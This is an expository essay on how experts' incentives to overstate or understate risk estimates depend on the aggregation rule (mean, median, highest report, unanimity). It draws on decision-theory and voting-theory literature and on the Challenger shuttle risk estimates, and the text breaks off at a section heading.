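# Strategic exaggeration by experts when extreme estimates drive the decision

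## How a panel's estimates become a decision, and what counts as exaggeration

Regulators, companies and safety boards often have to decide about a danger that nobody has yet measured. They can use expert elicitation, which Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes as asking specialists for considered judgments on something uncertain in their own field, often as probabilities. Numbers are useful because words are too vague. When members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board attached probabilities to the word "likely", their minimum values differed by a factor of ten thousand. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan recommends expert elicitation only when even the best available research won't provide enough knowledge in time for the decision.

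A decision maker uses some rule, written or unwritten, to turn a panel's estimates into one decision, and the experts often know roughly what the rule is. If the decision follows the most alarming estimate, a single expert can determine it, so an expert who cares about the outcome may report something other than what he or she believes. *Strategic exaggeration* means misreporting an estimate to influence the decision, and it includes understating a risk as well as overstating it. Even if a rule gives experts a reason to exaggerate, a particular expert may not have done so.

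An expert's *honest estimate* is the figure they believe. Their *report* is the figure they give to the panel or the decision maker, and their *target* is the panel figure they would most like to see used. A toxicologist might believe that a chemical has a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm, want the panel to settle on 12 per cent because regulators tend to react too weakly, and report 30 per cent to pull the panel's average up to 12. For an expert with no stake in the decision, all three numbers are usually the same.

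### The rules, and a panel of five

The *panel figure* is the single number that a rule produces from all the reports. Sorted from lowest to highest, the reports are r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎. The mean is their sum divided by n. A trimmed mean first drops a fixed number of reports at each end. The median is the middle report. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) treats the median as one of a family of quantile rules, each of which picks the report at a fixed rank. For a chosen p between 0 and 1, that rank is pn, rounded up to a whole number. The panel figure is the highest report when p is 1 and the lowest when p is 0.

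A *worst-case rule* is any rule under which the decision maker acts on the most alarming report. Taking the highest report is the simplest. The *maximin rule* works on the expected results of the options instead of on the probabilities. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, write it as a comparison of minimums:

choose f over g if min over experts i of Eᵢ[u(f)] ≥ min over experts i of Eᵢ[u(g)]

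Here Eᵢ[u(f)] is the expected value of option f according to expert i. Each option's score is the lowest expected value that any expert gives it, and the decision maker takes the option with the highest score. Bastianello and colleagues use this rule when the experts disagree. When every expert ranks f above g, the decision maker follows them, so any single expert can block a unanimous ranking by dissenting.

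Suppose five experts believe the probability of a serious harm is 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 per cent respectively. The project yields 20 if the harm does not occur and loses 80 if it does. Dropping the project yields 0. At probability p the expected result is 20(1 − p) − 80p = 20 − 100p, so the project is worth doing if p is below 20 per cent. If all five report honestly, the rules give the following results.

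| Rule | Formula for five reports | Panel figure | Expected result at that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest report | r₍₁₎ | 1% | 19 |
| Median | r₍₃₎ | 5% | 15 |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | (r₍₂₎ + r₍₃₎ + r₍₄₎) / 3 | 6% | 14 |
| Mean | (r₍₁₎ + … + r₍₅₎) / 5 | 6.8% | 13.2 |
| Quantile rule with p = 0.8 | r₍₄₎ | 10% | 10 |
| Highest report | r₍₅₎ | 15% | 5 |

If the experts report honestly, the decision maker approves the project under every one of these rules. The maximin rule also leads to approval, because the five experts would expect the project to yield 19, 17, 15, 10 and 5, and the lowest of these still beats 0. In this example maximin and the highest-report rule always lead to the same decision, because dropping the project yields 0 whatever anyone believes. With two risky options they can lead to different decisions, since the expert most pessimistic about one option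 may be fairly optimistic about the other. If the decision maker rejects this project under any of these rules, at least one expert has reported something other than an honest estimate.

An older form of maximin doesn't use experts' probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes it as choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The project's worst outcome is −80, so this rule rejects it even if all five experts think the harm nearly impossible. Experts would gain nothing by exaggerating their probabilities under this rule, but there would also be little reason to ask for them.

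Morgan would rather show the decision maker the range of judgments than compute a panel figure, because combining the judgments of experts who work from very different scientific models can produce a distribution that represents nobody's view. This is sensible advice about presentation, but it leaves the decision maker to combine the judgments. A minister who sees the range and says "one of them thinks it is 15 per cent, so we can't risk it" has used a worst-case rule without writing it down.

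### Sincere outliers and strategic reports

An expert who reports 15 per cent is sincere if they believe it, however far it is from the other estimates, but strategic if they believe 5 per cent and report 15 to move the decision. The decision maker sees the same number in both cases. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) say the basic difficulty of their subject is that researchers can never observe what a forecaster truly expects. They instead compare large numbers of forecasts with what happened afterwards and look for systematic bias where the incentives differ. A panel that meets once, about a catastrophe that may never happen, leaves no track record to test in this way.

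Honest mistakes also make exaggeration harder to identify. Morgan's slides summarize 21 studies with over 10,000 questions, in which people far too often gave ranges that were too narrow. He also warns that people judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. An expert who overrates a danger because of a recent accident is honestly mistaken, and reporting that estimate is not exaggeration in the sense used here.

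Theory can show whether a rule gives an expert with a given target a reason to misreport. Experiments can show whether people act on that reason, because the researcher controls the participants' private information. Records of working panels show what experts reported and what the panel then did, and surveys show which probabilities people state and how these differ between groups. With both records and surveys, researchers have to infer the honest estimate.

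One of the best-known accusations of exaggeration concerns low estimates of risk, although suspicion usually falls on the expert with the highest number. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident, describes estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman concluded that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for whatever purpose, be it for internal or external consumption", which reads like a charge of strategic understatement. But he also asked what caused management's "fantastic faith in the machinery", a phrase that implies sincere belief. The gap between the two groups' estimates is well documented,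 but there is no such record of what the managers privately believed, so the case is better evidence that they understated the risk than that they did so strategically.

### Three motives

Some experts want the panel to adopt their own honest estimate. Dietrich and List explain that averaging can still give them a reason to misreport it. A panelist who thinks the others' figures are too low can raise the average by reporting more than he or she believes, and one who thinks them too high can do the reverse. The expert at 15 per cent, facing a mean of 6.8, has this opportunity under averaging, but not under the median or the other quantile rules. Such an expert may not feel dishonest, since the aim is to bring the panel closer to what the expert takes to be the truth. Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from its use. Whether people take it depends on how much they know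 about the other reports, and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the result.

Other experts want a particular decision. Suppose the expert at 10 per cent thinks the official loss of 80 leaves out the damage to a neighbouring town, and would put the loss at 200. By that reckoning the project has an expected result of 18 − 20 = −2 and should stop. The decision maker, who still uses 80, will stop only if the panel figure exceeds 20 per cent, so the expert's target is a panel figure above 20, despite an honest estimate of 10. The candid course is to dispute the loss figure of 80. Reporting a higher probability may be quicker, but it disguises a disagreement about values as one about facts. A sponsor of the project would like a panel figure under 20, whatever the sponsor's honest estimate. Each target is a range because the decision is yes or no, and every figure on the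 preferred side of the threshold serves equally well.

The third motive, reputation, has less to do with the panel. The handbook chapter *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* points out that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention, so coming first is far more rewarding than coming second. Forecasters might then exaggerate their private information for a small chance of being the only one who is right. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, similarly find that forecasts end up too far apart in winner-take-all contests. Fear of having the worst forecast instead draws forecasters towards the crowd. Hoga and Lehmann also describe the "forecaster's dilemma" of Lerch and colleagues, in which the public looks back at forecasts only after a disaster, so those who always predicted calamity look better than more skilled rivals.

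Strictly speaking, strategic exaggeration is meant to move the decision, so it excludes estimates that experts distort for the sake of their reputation. The two can look identical in the data, but they respond to different remedies. Replacing the mean with a median removes an incentive to shift the panel's estimate, but it doesn't deter an expert who wants to be quoted in the newspaper.

### Why anyone uses a worst-case rule

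A worst-case rule needs some defence if it lets one expert determine the decision. Part of that defence comes from past cases such as asbestos, an example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Authorities disregarded early warnings for lack of proof, and by the time the link to lung disease was established, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Consensus procedures can leave out such warnings. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts often hold a wider range of opinions than official risk assessments report. It describes the inclusion of views held by only one or two people as an advantage of elicitation.

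Feynman lists four estimates of the risk from the shuttle's main engines alone: 1 in 100,000 from management, 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. Nobody at NASA computed a panel figure, but if the consultant's estimate is taken as 1.5 in 100, the mean is about 1 in 220 and the median about 1 in 580. The mean is roughly a third of the consultant's estimate. The median is only about a ninth, because a median resists extreme estimates whether they are true or false.

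The Challenger accident bears on the estimates for the shuttle as a whole, but not on those four figures, because the engines did not cause it. It happened on the shuttle's 25th flight. If the engineers' 1 in 100 had been correct, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights would have been about 22 per cent, against about 1 in 4,000 on management's figure. A later NASA study, according to a press report carried by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, which would mean that even the engineers had been too optimistic.

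There are also more principled reasons to attend to the worst case, and *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two. The first is ambiguity aversion, the view that someone who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is risk avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad scenarios for their own sake. Ambiguity aversion fits a divided panel well. Bastianello and colleagues add that a decision maker could avoid the disagreement by following one expert, but that there seems to be no objective way to pick the best one.

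Maximin is not always a good rule, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that pays 7 in favourable circumstances and 6 otherwise with one that pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the favourable circumstances are 99 per cent likely and the expected payoffs are about 7 and 14.9. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which discusses hazards to which nobody can assign a probability, warns that eliminating the worst case may impose high costs, forgo large benefits or create new uncertain risks.

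The worst-case rule doesn't always favour intervention either. The encyclopedia retells a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. One scientific opinion holds that adding iron acetate will save it, a second that the lake will recover anyway, and a third that it will die anyway. The lake's death counts as −12 and the treatment's side effects as −5. Treatment then has a worst case of −17 and doing nothing has a worst case of −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Without the third opinion, the worst case of treatment would be −5 and maximin would favour treatment, so here the most pessimistic opinion tips the decision towards inaction.

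Defenders of maximin therefore restrict it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose conditions the encyclopedia sets out, would apply it only where knowledge of the likelihoods is absent or extremely insecure, the decision makers care little for gains above the minimum the rule guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The first condition is a problem for panels whose members have a stake in the decision, because when the likelihoods are that insecure, the decision maker has little basis for calling an extreme report false. The main protection against exaggeration is then the last condition, but somebody has to judge which threats are realistic, quite possibly with the help of the same experts.

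## Theory: what one expert can do under a worst-case rule

The five experts in the earlier example believe the probability of harm is 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 per cent, and the decision maker drops the project if the panel figure exceeds 20 per cent. The expert at 10 per cent wants it dropped, because the official loss of 80 leaves out the damage to a neighbouring town. If the other four report honestly, the rule determines whether this expert can stop the project alone.

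| Rule | Panel figure if this expert reports 100% | Report that stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest report | 1% | none |
| Median | 5% | none |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | 7.7% | none |
| Quantile rule with p = 0.8 | 15% | none |
| Mean | 24.8% | anything above 76% |
| Highest report | 100% | anything above 20% |

The other four reports add up to 24, so the mean is (24 + r) / 5, where r is this expert's report. The mean exceeds 20 only if r exceeds 76. Under the highest-report rule, a report of 21 is enough. The project breaks even if r is exactly 76 under the mean rule, or exactly 20 under the highest-report rule. The median stays at 5 however high r is.

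Going from 10 to 21 is a modest exaggeration that puts the expert six points above a colleague who reported sincerely, and the decision maker would have no particular reason to doubt it. A report of 77 would be about five times the next highest figure and would probably attract questions. A worst-case rule therefore makes it easier for the expert to stop the project and to do so without being noticed.

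Under the highest-report rule, a single expert has a veto, meaning the power to block an option whatever the others report. Once someone has reported 21, no colleague can lower the panel figure. Maximin gives the same power, since in this example it always leads to the same decision. An expert can use the veto only to stop the project, and no report can revive it once a colleague has blocked it. Under the mean, colleagues can offset a high report. If the other four all report zero, even a report of 100 raises the mean only to 20, which is not enough to stop the project.

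A larger panel makes it harder for a lone objector to stop the project under the averaging rule, but makes it more likely that someone will stop it under the highest-report rule. Suppose the other panelists average 6 per cent, as they do here. In a panel of six, a lone objector who wants to push the mean past 20 per cent must report more than 90 per cent. In a panel of seven, the report would have to exceed 104 per cent, which is impossible. Under the highest-report rule, any one member can stop the project, whatever the panel's size. If each expert independently had a 5 per cent chance of being willing to misreport to stop it, the chance of at least one such expert would be 23 per cent in a panel of five and 64 per cent in a panel of twenty.

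### Crossing a threshold and choosing a margin

In a yes-or-no decision, reports of 21, 50 and 99 all have the same effect under the highest-report rule. An expert who knows the threshold can exaggerate just enough to cross it, but one who has to guess has a reason to go higher, because the only harm from overshooting is lost credibility. Keeping the threshold secret might therefore produce more extreme reports.

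Only some experts face this temptation. An expert who puts the loss at 200 would calculate 20(1 − p) − 200p = 20 − 220p, which falls to zero at about 9 per cent. If this expert's honest estimate is 5 per cent, he or she is content to see the project go ahead, and if it is 25 per cent, an honest report already stops the project. The expert has a reason to exaggerate only if the honest estimate lies between his or her own threshold of about 9 per cent and the official one of 20 per cent. This range widens as disagreement about losses grows.

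Graded decisions work differently. Suppose a regulator sets the distance between a chemical store and the nearest houses at 10 metres for every percentage point of the panel figure. An expert whose honest estimate is 10 per cent thinks the distance should be 180 metres, and so wants a panel figure of 18 per cent. If the other reports are 1, 3, 5 and 15 per cent, the expert can get that figure under the highest-report rule by reporting 18 per cent. Reporting 30 per cent would produce a distance of 300 metres, which the expert considers wasteful. If the panel figure were the mean, the expert would have to report 66 per cent to bring it to 18.

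Under the highest-report rule, an expert can do no better than to report their target. Let t be the target and M the highest report among the others. If M is below t, reporting t makes the panel figure exactly t. If M is at or above t, any report up to M leaves the panel figure at M, and a higher report moves it further from the target. The expert doesn't need to know M, because t is the best report in both cases. The argument assumes *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that the expert has one target and likes the panel figure less the further it moves from that target on either side. Under that assumption the rule is *strategy-proof*, which means that nobody can gain by reporting something other than their target.

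Under a worst-case rule, experts who only want the panel figure to be as close as possible to what they believe do best by reporting honestly, so the usual claim that the rule gives everyone a reason to exaggerate is wrong. Dietrich and List reach the same result with a more general argument. They say an expert has an opportunity to manipulate if the panel figure differs from his or her sincere judgment and some misreport would move it towards that judgment. No quantile rule, including the highest-report rule, creates such an opportunity. In the example, the panel figure is already where the expert at 15 per cent wants it, and the expert at 1 per cent would like to lower it but can't.

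A worst-case rule therefore gives an expert a reason to exaggerate only if the expert has a stake in the decision, meaning a target that differs from their honest estimate. The stake need not be financial, since a different view of the losses is enough.

A strategy-proof rule can still produce a poor estimate. If five experts make independent, normally distributed errors around the true figure, the highest of their honest reports will be about 1.2 standard deviations too high on average. With twenty experts, it will be about 1.9 too high. A decision maker who attributed this error to exaggeration would be mistaking a statistical effect for dishonesty.

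### The mirror case

Some decision makers act against a danger only when every expert agrees that it is serious. The panel figure is then the lowest report, so any one expert can prevent action by reporting a low enough figure. Suppose new evidence raises the five honest estimates to 22, 25, 30, 35 and 40 per cent. If all five report honestly, the lowest report is 22 and the project stops. But any one of them can save it by reporting 19, which for the expert at 22 is an understatement of only three points. Under the mean, nobody could save the project alone. Even if the expert at 40 reported zero, the mean would still be 22.4.

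So an observer can't tell from the phrase "the panel must be unanimous" which way experts have reason to misreport, because that depends on which option needs unanimous support. If every panelist must consent before a new product goes on sale, an opponent has reason to overstate the risk. The maker's ally has reason to understate it if the panel must agree unanimously to withdraw a product already on sale. The authorities that disregarded early warnings about asbestos for lack of proof were closer to the second arrangement, under which a sincere sceptic and a strategic one would have had the same power to delay action.

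### When every expert wants the right decision

Even experts who fully share the decision maker's aim can have a reason to misreport under a worst-case rule, usually by understating.

Suppose five experts assess a project that is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each has one private piece of evidence, which correctly indicates danger or safety 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The project stops if any expert raises an alarm. All five want to stop it if the probability of danger exceeds 10 per cent, and to continue it otherwise.

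An expert whose evidence points to danger might think the choice obvious, since on that evidence alone the probability of danger is 80 per cent. But the alarm changes the decision only if the other four stay silent. If anyone else raises an alarm, the project stops anyway. In the language of voting theory, the expert is *pivotal* only when the four others are silent. If those four report truthfully, their silence means that all four hold evidence of safety. Evidence of danger multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and evidence of safety divides them by 4. The odds of danger are then

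1 × 4 × (1/4)⁴ = 1/64

which is a probability of 1 in 65, or about 1.5 per cent. An expert who would stop the project only above 10 per cent therefore does better to stay silent.

This can't be the whole story, because if everyone stays silent regardless of their evidence, silence no longer says anything about safety. The lone expert is then back at 80 per cent and should raise the alarm. An *equilibrium* is a set of reports from which no expert would gain by changing theirs alone. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, each expert with evidence of danger raises the alarm with some probability a, chosen so that the chance of danger, when that expert is pivotal, is exactly 10 per cent:

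4 × [(1 − 0.8a) / (1 − 0.2a)]⁴ = 1/9

The solution is a ≈ 0.82, so experts withhold nearly one warning in five. The table compares the results with those of a rule that requires two alarms.

| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous project goes ahead | Safe project stops |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm stops it, all report truthfully | 0.03% | 67% |
| One alarm stops it, experts in equilibrium | 0.5% | 59% |
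| Two alarms stop it, all report truthfully | 0.7% | 26% |

These experts do slightly better in equilibrium, where some warnings are withheld, than they would if everyone told the truth. The comparison uses their threshold of 10 per cent, which means that they regard letting a dangerous project through as nine times as bad as losing a safe one. By withholding warnings, they partly compensate for a rule that is too sensitive for their purposes. If they could pool their evidence, they would stop the project when at least two of the five pieces pointed to danger. The two-alarm rule does this, roughly halves their expected loss, and gives no one a reason to misreport.

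Stopping the project on a single alarm may be the right rule for a graver danger, if people really would stop it at a probability of 1 per cent. Experts with that threshold should sound the alarm even if they know that the other four have evidence of safety, because the probability of danger is still 1 in 65, which is above 1 per cent.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) develops this kind of reasoning for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, which suggests guilt. Jurors may therefore vote to convict despite private evidence of innocence. In the model, such a jury can often convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and a larger jury may convict innocent defendants more often than a smaller one.

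The panel of five is equivalent to such a jury, where approving the project corresponds to conviction and raising an alarm to a vote to acquit. If the panel has twelve experts instead of five and nothing else changes, each expert with evidence of danger raises the alarm only about 42 per cent of the time in equilibrium. The larger panel has more evidence but makes more mistakes of both kinds. The chance that a dangerous project goes ahead rises from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, and the chance that a safe one stops rises from 59 to 65 per cent. As the panel grows further, the two error rates level off near 0.8 and 70 per cent, although a panel that pooled its evidence would eventually make almost no mistakes.

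Real experts may not work out what their colleagues' silence implies, although in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) a large fraction of the subjects did vote against their own evidence under unanimity. A more basic objection is that committee members talk to each other. Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), adds communication and the possibility of a mistrial to the jury model. It identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and finds that unanimity then performs better than any alternative. In the five-expert example, a straw poll before the decision would be enough. The experts would count the pieces of evidence that point to danger and all vote the same way, depending on whether there were at least two. The one-alarm rule would then do no harm, because nobody would raise a formal alarm over a single piece of evidence.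 But this depends on the experts agreeing how much evidence is enough.

### Exaggeration and counter-exaggeration

In practice committee members often want somewhat different things while still caring about the facts. Li, Rosen and Suen (2001), in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, model two members who must accept or reject a proposal, such as hiring a candidate. Each has private evidence of varying strength. Member A would accept if

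lᵃ × lᵇ ≥ kᵃ

where lᵃ and lᵇ measure how strongly each member's evidence favours acceptance, and kᵃ is the cost to A of a wrong acceptance relative to a wrong rejection, adjusted for A's prior belief. Member B uses the same test with a different cost ratio, kᵇ. If A is keener than B, there is a middle range of evidence in which A wants to accept and B wants to reject. Outside that range they agree, as when both would hire an outstanding candidate from either one's field.

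Suppose the committee accepts whenever the two members' combined reports pass an agreed standard. A then gains by overstating the case for acceptance, and B by understating it. Li and colleagues prove that if the members' cost ratios differ, no fixed rule that responds to every small change in the evidence can lead both to reveal it exactly. The evidence can influence the decision only through broad categories, the simplest being "yes" and "no". The more the members' interests diverge, the fewer categories they can use.

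Li and colleagues describe a scoring scheme in which each member gives a score from 0 to 9 and the committee accepts if the total exceeds 8.5. If the conflict is great enough, there is an equilibrium in which members give only 0 or 9. The scores are then votes, even though the scale appears to measure strength of evidence. Similarly, an expert on a divided panel who gives a probability of 90 per cent could be doing little more than voting to stop.

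Members also respond to each other's exaggeration. Li and colleagues analyse a rule under which one vote is enough to accept. As B becomes more inclined to reject, B demands stronger evidence before voting to accept. A responds by demanding less, and B then demands even stronger evidence. They end up disagreeing over more cases than their interests alone would imply. Strategic voting also makes them disagree about the voting rule when their interests differ less. In a numerical example where the members' cost ratios are 2 − d and 2 + d, they start to prefer different rules when d reaches about 0.38 if they vote strategically, compared with about 1.36 if they set their standards cooperatively.

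An expert who suspects that a colleague has seen better data, however, has a reason to hold back. When a single vote is enough to reject, as under the worst-case rule, each member votes to reject less readily than if deciding alone, because a vote to accept leaves the decision to a colleague who may have better evidence. This holds however strongly a member leans towards rejection. Li and colleagues also find that if one member's information improves, the other casts the decisive vote less often. The earlier veto calculation therefore describes an expert whose honest estimate already takes account of whatever the others know.

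Li and colleagues show that in their model, both members do better in a committee with a suitable voting rule than if either decided alone, despite the distortions.

### Talking before the vote

Discussion helps when members agree on how much evidence is enough to decide. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) study what happens when members may disagree about this. In their example, three jurors each hold one piece of evidence, correct with probability p, about a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. A cautious juror would convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while a less cautious juror would convict if at least one does. Jurors know their own type but not the others'. Before the vote, they announce their evidence in a straw poll, and nobody can check whether they are telling the truth.

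Suppose a juror who is readier to convict has evidence of innocence, and the other two announce their evidence truthfully. Under unanimity, falsely announcing "guilty" changes the verdict only when both of the others have evidence of guilt and at least one of them is cautious. The readier juror wants a conviction in that case, so the lie helps. If the straw poll instead reveals that the other two have evidence of innocence, the juror can veto a conviction by voting to acquit, which removes the risk in lying.

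Under majority rule the same lie can backfire. It might persuade two cautious colleagues who both hold evidence of guilt, which this juror would welcome. But it might also persuade two readier colleagues to convict when all three pieces of evidence point to innocence, and one vote to acquit would not stop them. If q is the probability that a juror is cautious, Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that the readier juror does best to tell the truth when

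((1 − q) / q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / ((1 − p)³ + p³)

If evidence is right 80 per cent of the time and there are equal numbers of each type, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 0.31. For a readier juror with evidence of innocence, the lie would have a 4 per cent chance of helping and a 13 per cent chance of hurting.

The same result applies to a safety panel on which one objection stops a project, with approval taking the place of conviction. The expert with a reason to lie in discussion is then the one readier to approve. That expert can play down a warning sign to keep cautious colleagues from objecting, and can still object if the discussion turns up something worse. A worst-case rule may therefore reward overstating risk in the final reports and understating it in the discussion beforehand. Anyone who looked only at the final reports would miss the understatement.

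Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that, under unanimity, an equilibrium in which everyone reveals all their evidence exists only if the members are certain always to agree on which evidence justifies action. The theorem covers only full disclosure, so it does not show how much useful information members with mild differences would still share. If the members' preferences differ and everyone knows what they are, full disclosure fails under any voting rule, including majority rule, a result Austen-Smith and Feddersen credit to Coughlan. They conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a debate, as panels that begin with declarations of interest do, can discourage them from sharing evidence.

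Concern for reputation further complicates the comparison. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2005) model a committee whose members agree on the value of a risky project but also want outsiders to think them competent. Competent members would tend to see the same thing, so disagreement looks bad. If the committee approves the project only when all its members hold favourable evidence, approval signals agreement, which makes it attractive regardless of the project's merits. They find that when members can't manipulate their information, requiring unanimity protects the public because it makes the member who cares least about reputation decisive. If members can manipulate their information, however, unanimity may lead those who care more about their reputations to talk up the project before the vote.

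### Two ways to limit the veto

A decision maker who still wants to guard against the worst case could ignore any extreme report that comes without reasons. Mathis (2011) extends Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model to committees whose members can provide verifiable evidence. An expert who must produce a test result can't invent one, but can leave out a reassuring one. This works if colleagues don't know that the expert ran the test, but if they do know, they can draw conclusions from the missing result.

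Probabilities are also hard to check, because evidence rarely fixes a single figure. The expert at 15 per cent needs to raise the report by only a third to stop the project, and the expert at 10 per cent needs to double it. In the shuttle case Feynman described, estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of a thousand. A reviewer strict enough to reject 21 from someone whose evidence supports 10 would also reject many sincere estimates. Requiring reasons is more useful against a report of 77, which the expert would need if the decision used the mean, than against the small exaggeration that is enough under a worst-case rule. It could also silence an expert who is right before the proof exists, as with asbestos. Whoever decides which reasons are good enough also gains much of the power that the veto gave the objector.

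The other possibility is to weight the worst case against the best one, which decision theorists call the Hurwicz criterion. Suppose the panel figure is the average of the highest and lowest reports. With honest reports it is (15 + 1) / 2 = 8 per cent. The expert at 10 per cent who wants the project stopped must now report more than 39, instead of more than 20. This is an improvement, since 40 is harder to pass off as sincere than 21. But one expert can still veto the project, because any report above 40 stops it even if all the others report zero. To remove the veto, the decision maker would have to reduce the weight on the highest report to a fifth or less, which would leave little of the worst-case rule.

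Mixing in the average of all the reports does even less. If the panel figure is half the highest report plus half the average, the expert at 10 per cent can stop the project by reporting 30 per cent.

Both mixtures make it harder for an expert who wants to stop the project, but they also give up the main advantage of the pure rule, because they give honest outliers a reason to misreport. Under the highest-report rule, the expert who sincerely believes 15 per cent, and only wants the panel to believe it too, has no reason to exaggerate. When the panel figure is the average of the highest and lowest reports, that expert's honest report produces a figure of 8, which the expert can raise to 15 by reporting 29. By Dietrich and List's definition this is an opportunity to manipulate, even though the expert has no stake in the project.

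Acting on the second-highest report prevents one expert from stopping the project alone. In a panel of five, this is the quantile rule with p = 0.8, so it remains strategy-proof. It is also the two-alarm rule from the earlier example, because the second-highest report exceeds the threshold exactly when at least two reports do. Two experts with the same stake could still defeat it if both reported 21. A lone expert who is right also goes unheeded. Of the four estimates Feynman reported for the shuttle's engines, the second-highest was 1 in 300, several times lower than the independent consultant's 1 or 2 in 100.

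## Theory: why averages invite extreme reports and medians resist them

Under the mean, every expert can always move the panel figure. In the panel of five, raising one report by a point raises the mean by 0.2 points, whatever the others report. The mean therefore gives even disinterested experts a reason to misreport, unlike a worst-case rule. Suppose none of the five has a stake in the project. Their targets are their honest estimates of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 per cent, and they may report any number from 0 to 100.

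They now revise their reports in turn, starting with the least worried. Each chooses the report that brings the mean as close as possible to his or her own target.

| | Expert at 1% | Expert at 3% | Expert at 5% | Expert at 10% | Expert at 15% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 6.8 |
| After one round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 15 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 65 | 15 |
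| After three rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 15 |

The first three experts report zero because they think the mean is too high, or would think so once the others had moved. When the expert whose estimate is 10 takes a turn, the other reports add up to 15, so a report of 35 brings the mean to 10. The expert whose estimate is 15 then reports 40, which raises the mean to 15. The expert at 10 now thinks the mean is too high and lowers their report, first to 10 and then to 0. After three rounds, no expert can gain by changing only their own report, and the panel's figure is 15 per cent instead of 6.8.

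All five experts believe the risk lies between 1 and 15 per cent. Anyone who saw only their final reports would think four of them saw no danger and the fifth thought disaster likely.

Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy analysed this kind of equilibrium in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2005). Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* illustrates their result with a volleyball team that has 100 euros to divide between balls and jerseys. Three members want to spend 25, 40 and 65 euros on balls. In equilibrium they vote for 0, 20 and 100, and the mean is 40. Any other outcome that suited one member better would suit another worse.

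Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*. If the experts' targets all differ, then in every equilibrium at most one expert reports a value strictly inside the scale, and the rest report one of its ends. An expert whose report is strictly inside the scale could move the mean either up or down, so if that expert doesn't want to, the mean must already be at his or her target. The mean can match only one expert's target, so no more than one expert can report a value inside the scale.

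The theorem also covers weighted averages. It assumes that the experts know one another's targets, but they can reach the same equilibrium without that knowledge by adjusting in turn to the latest reports, as in the table. They can do this on a panel that circulates its members' figures and invites revisions.

Experts who report only once, and have to guess what their colleagues want, exaggerate less. Li, Wu and colleagues show that in a panel of five with equal weights, an expert with target t should report

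r = 5t − (the expected sum of the other four reports)

or the nearest end of the scale if r falls outside it. Suppose each expert knows only that every colleague's target is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. In equilibrium, experts with targets of 1, 3 or 5 report 0, those at 10 report about 12, and those at 15 report about 37. A panel with one expert of each kind then has a mean of 9.6. This is less extreme than 15, but still well above the honest 6.8.

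The 5 in the formula is one divided by the expert's weight. If the decision maker distrusts an expert and halves that weight, the expert has to exaggerate twice as much to have the same effect. The lower weight still limits the damage, since even a report of 100 then adds 10 points to the panel figure instead of 20.

### Why rare risks leave more room to overstate

Reports can't go below zero, so experts who think a small risk is overrated can't lower the mean much. The expert at 1 per cent can lower it by only 0.2 points, and the four least worried experts together by 3.8. The expert at 15 per cent can raise it by 17 points alone. If the honest estimates were near 50 per cent, each side could move the mean about equally far.

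In a very large panel, experts who want a figure higher than the mean report 100 and the rest report 0, so the mean settles where it equals the percentage of experts who want a higher figure. Suppose 10 per cent of the members put a risk at 10 per cent and everyone else puts it at zero. If they all reported honestly, the mean would be 1 per cent. Instead, the first group reports 100 and the others report 0, so the panel figure is 10 per cent, ten times the honest mean.

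More generally, if m is the honest mean written as a fraction, the strategic figure can lie anywhere from 1 − √(1 − m) to √m. For an honest mean of 50 per cent, the range is 29 to 71 per cent, which extends equally far below and above the mean. For an honest mean of 1 per cent, the range is about 0.5 to 10 per cent, so exaggeration can lower the figure for this rare risk by at most about half but can raise it tenfold.

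### The geometric mean rewards understatement

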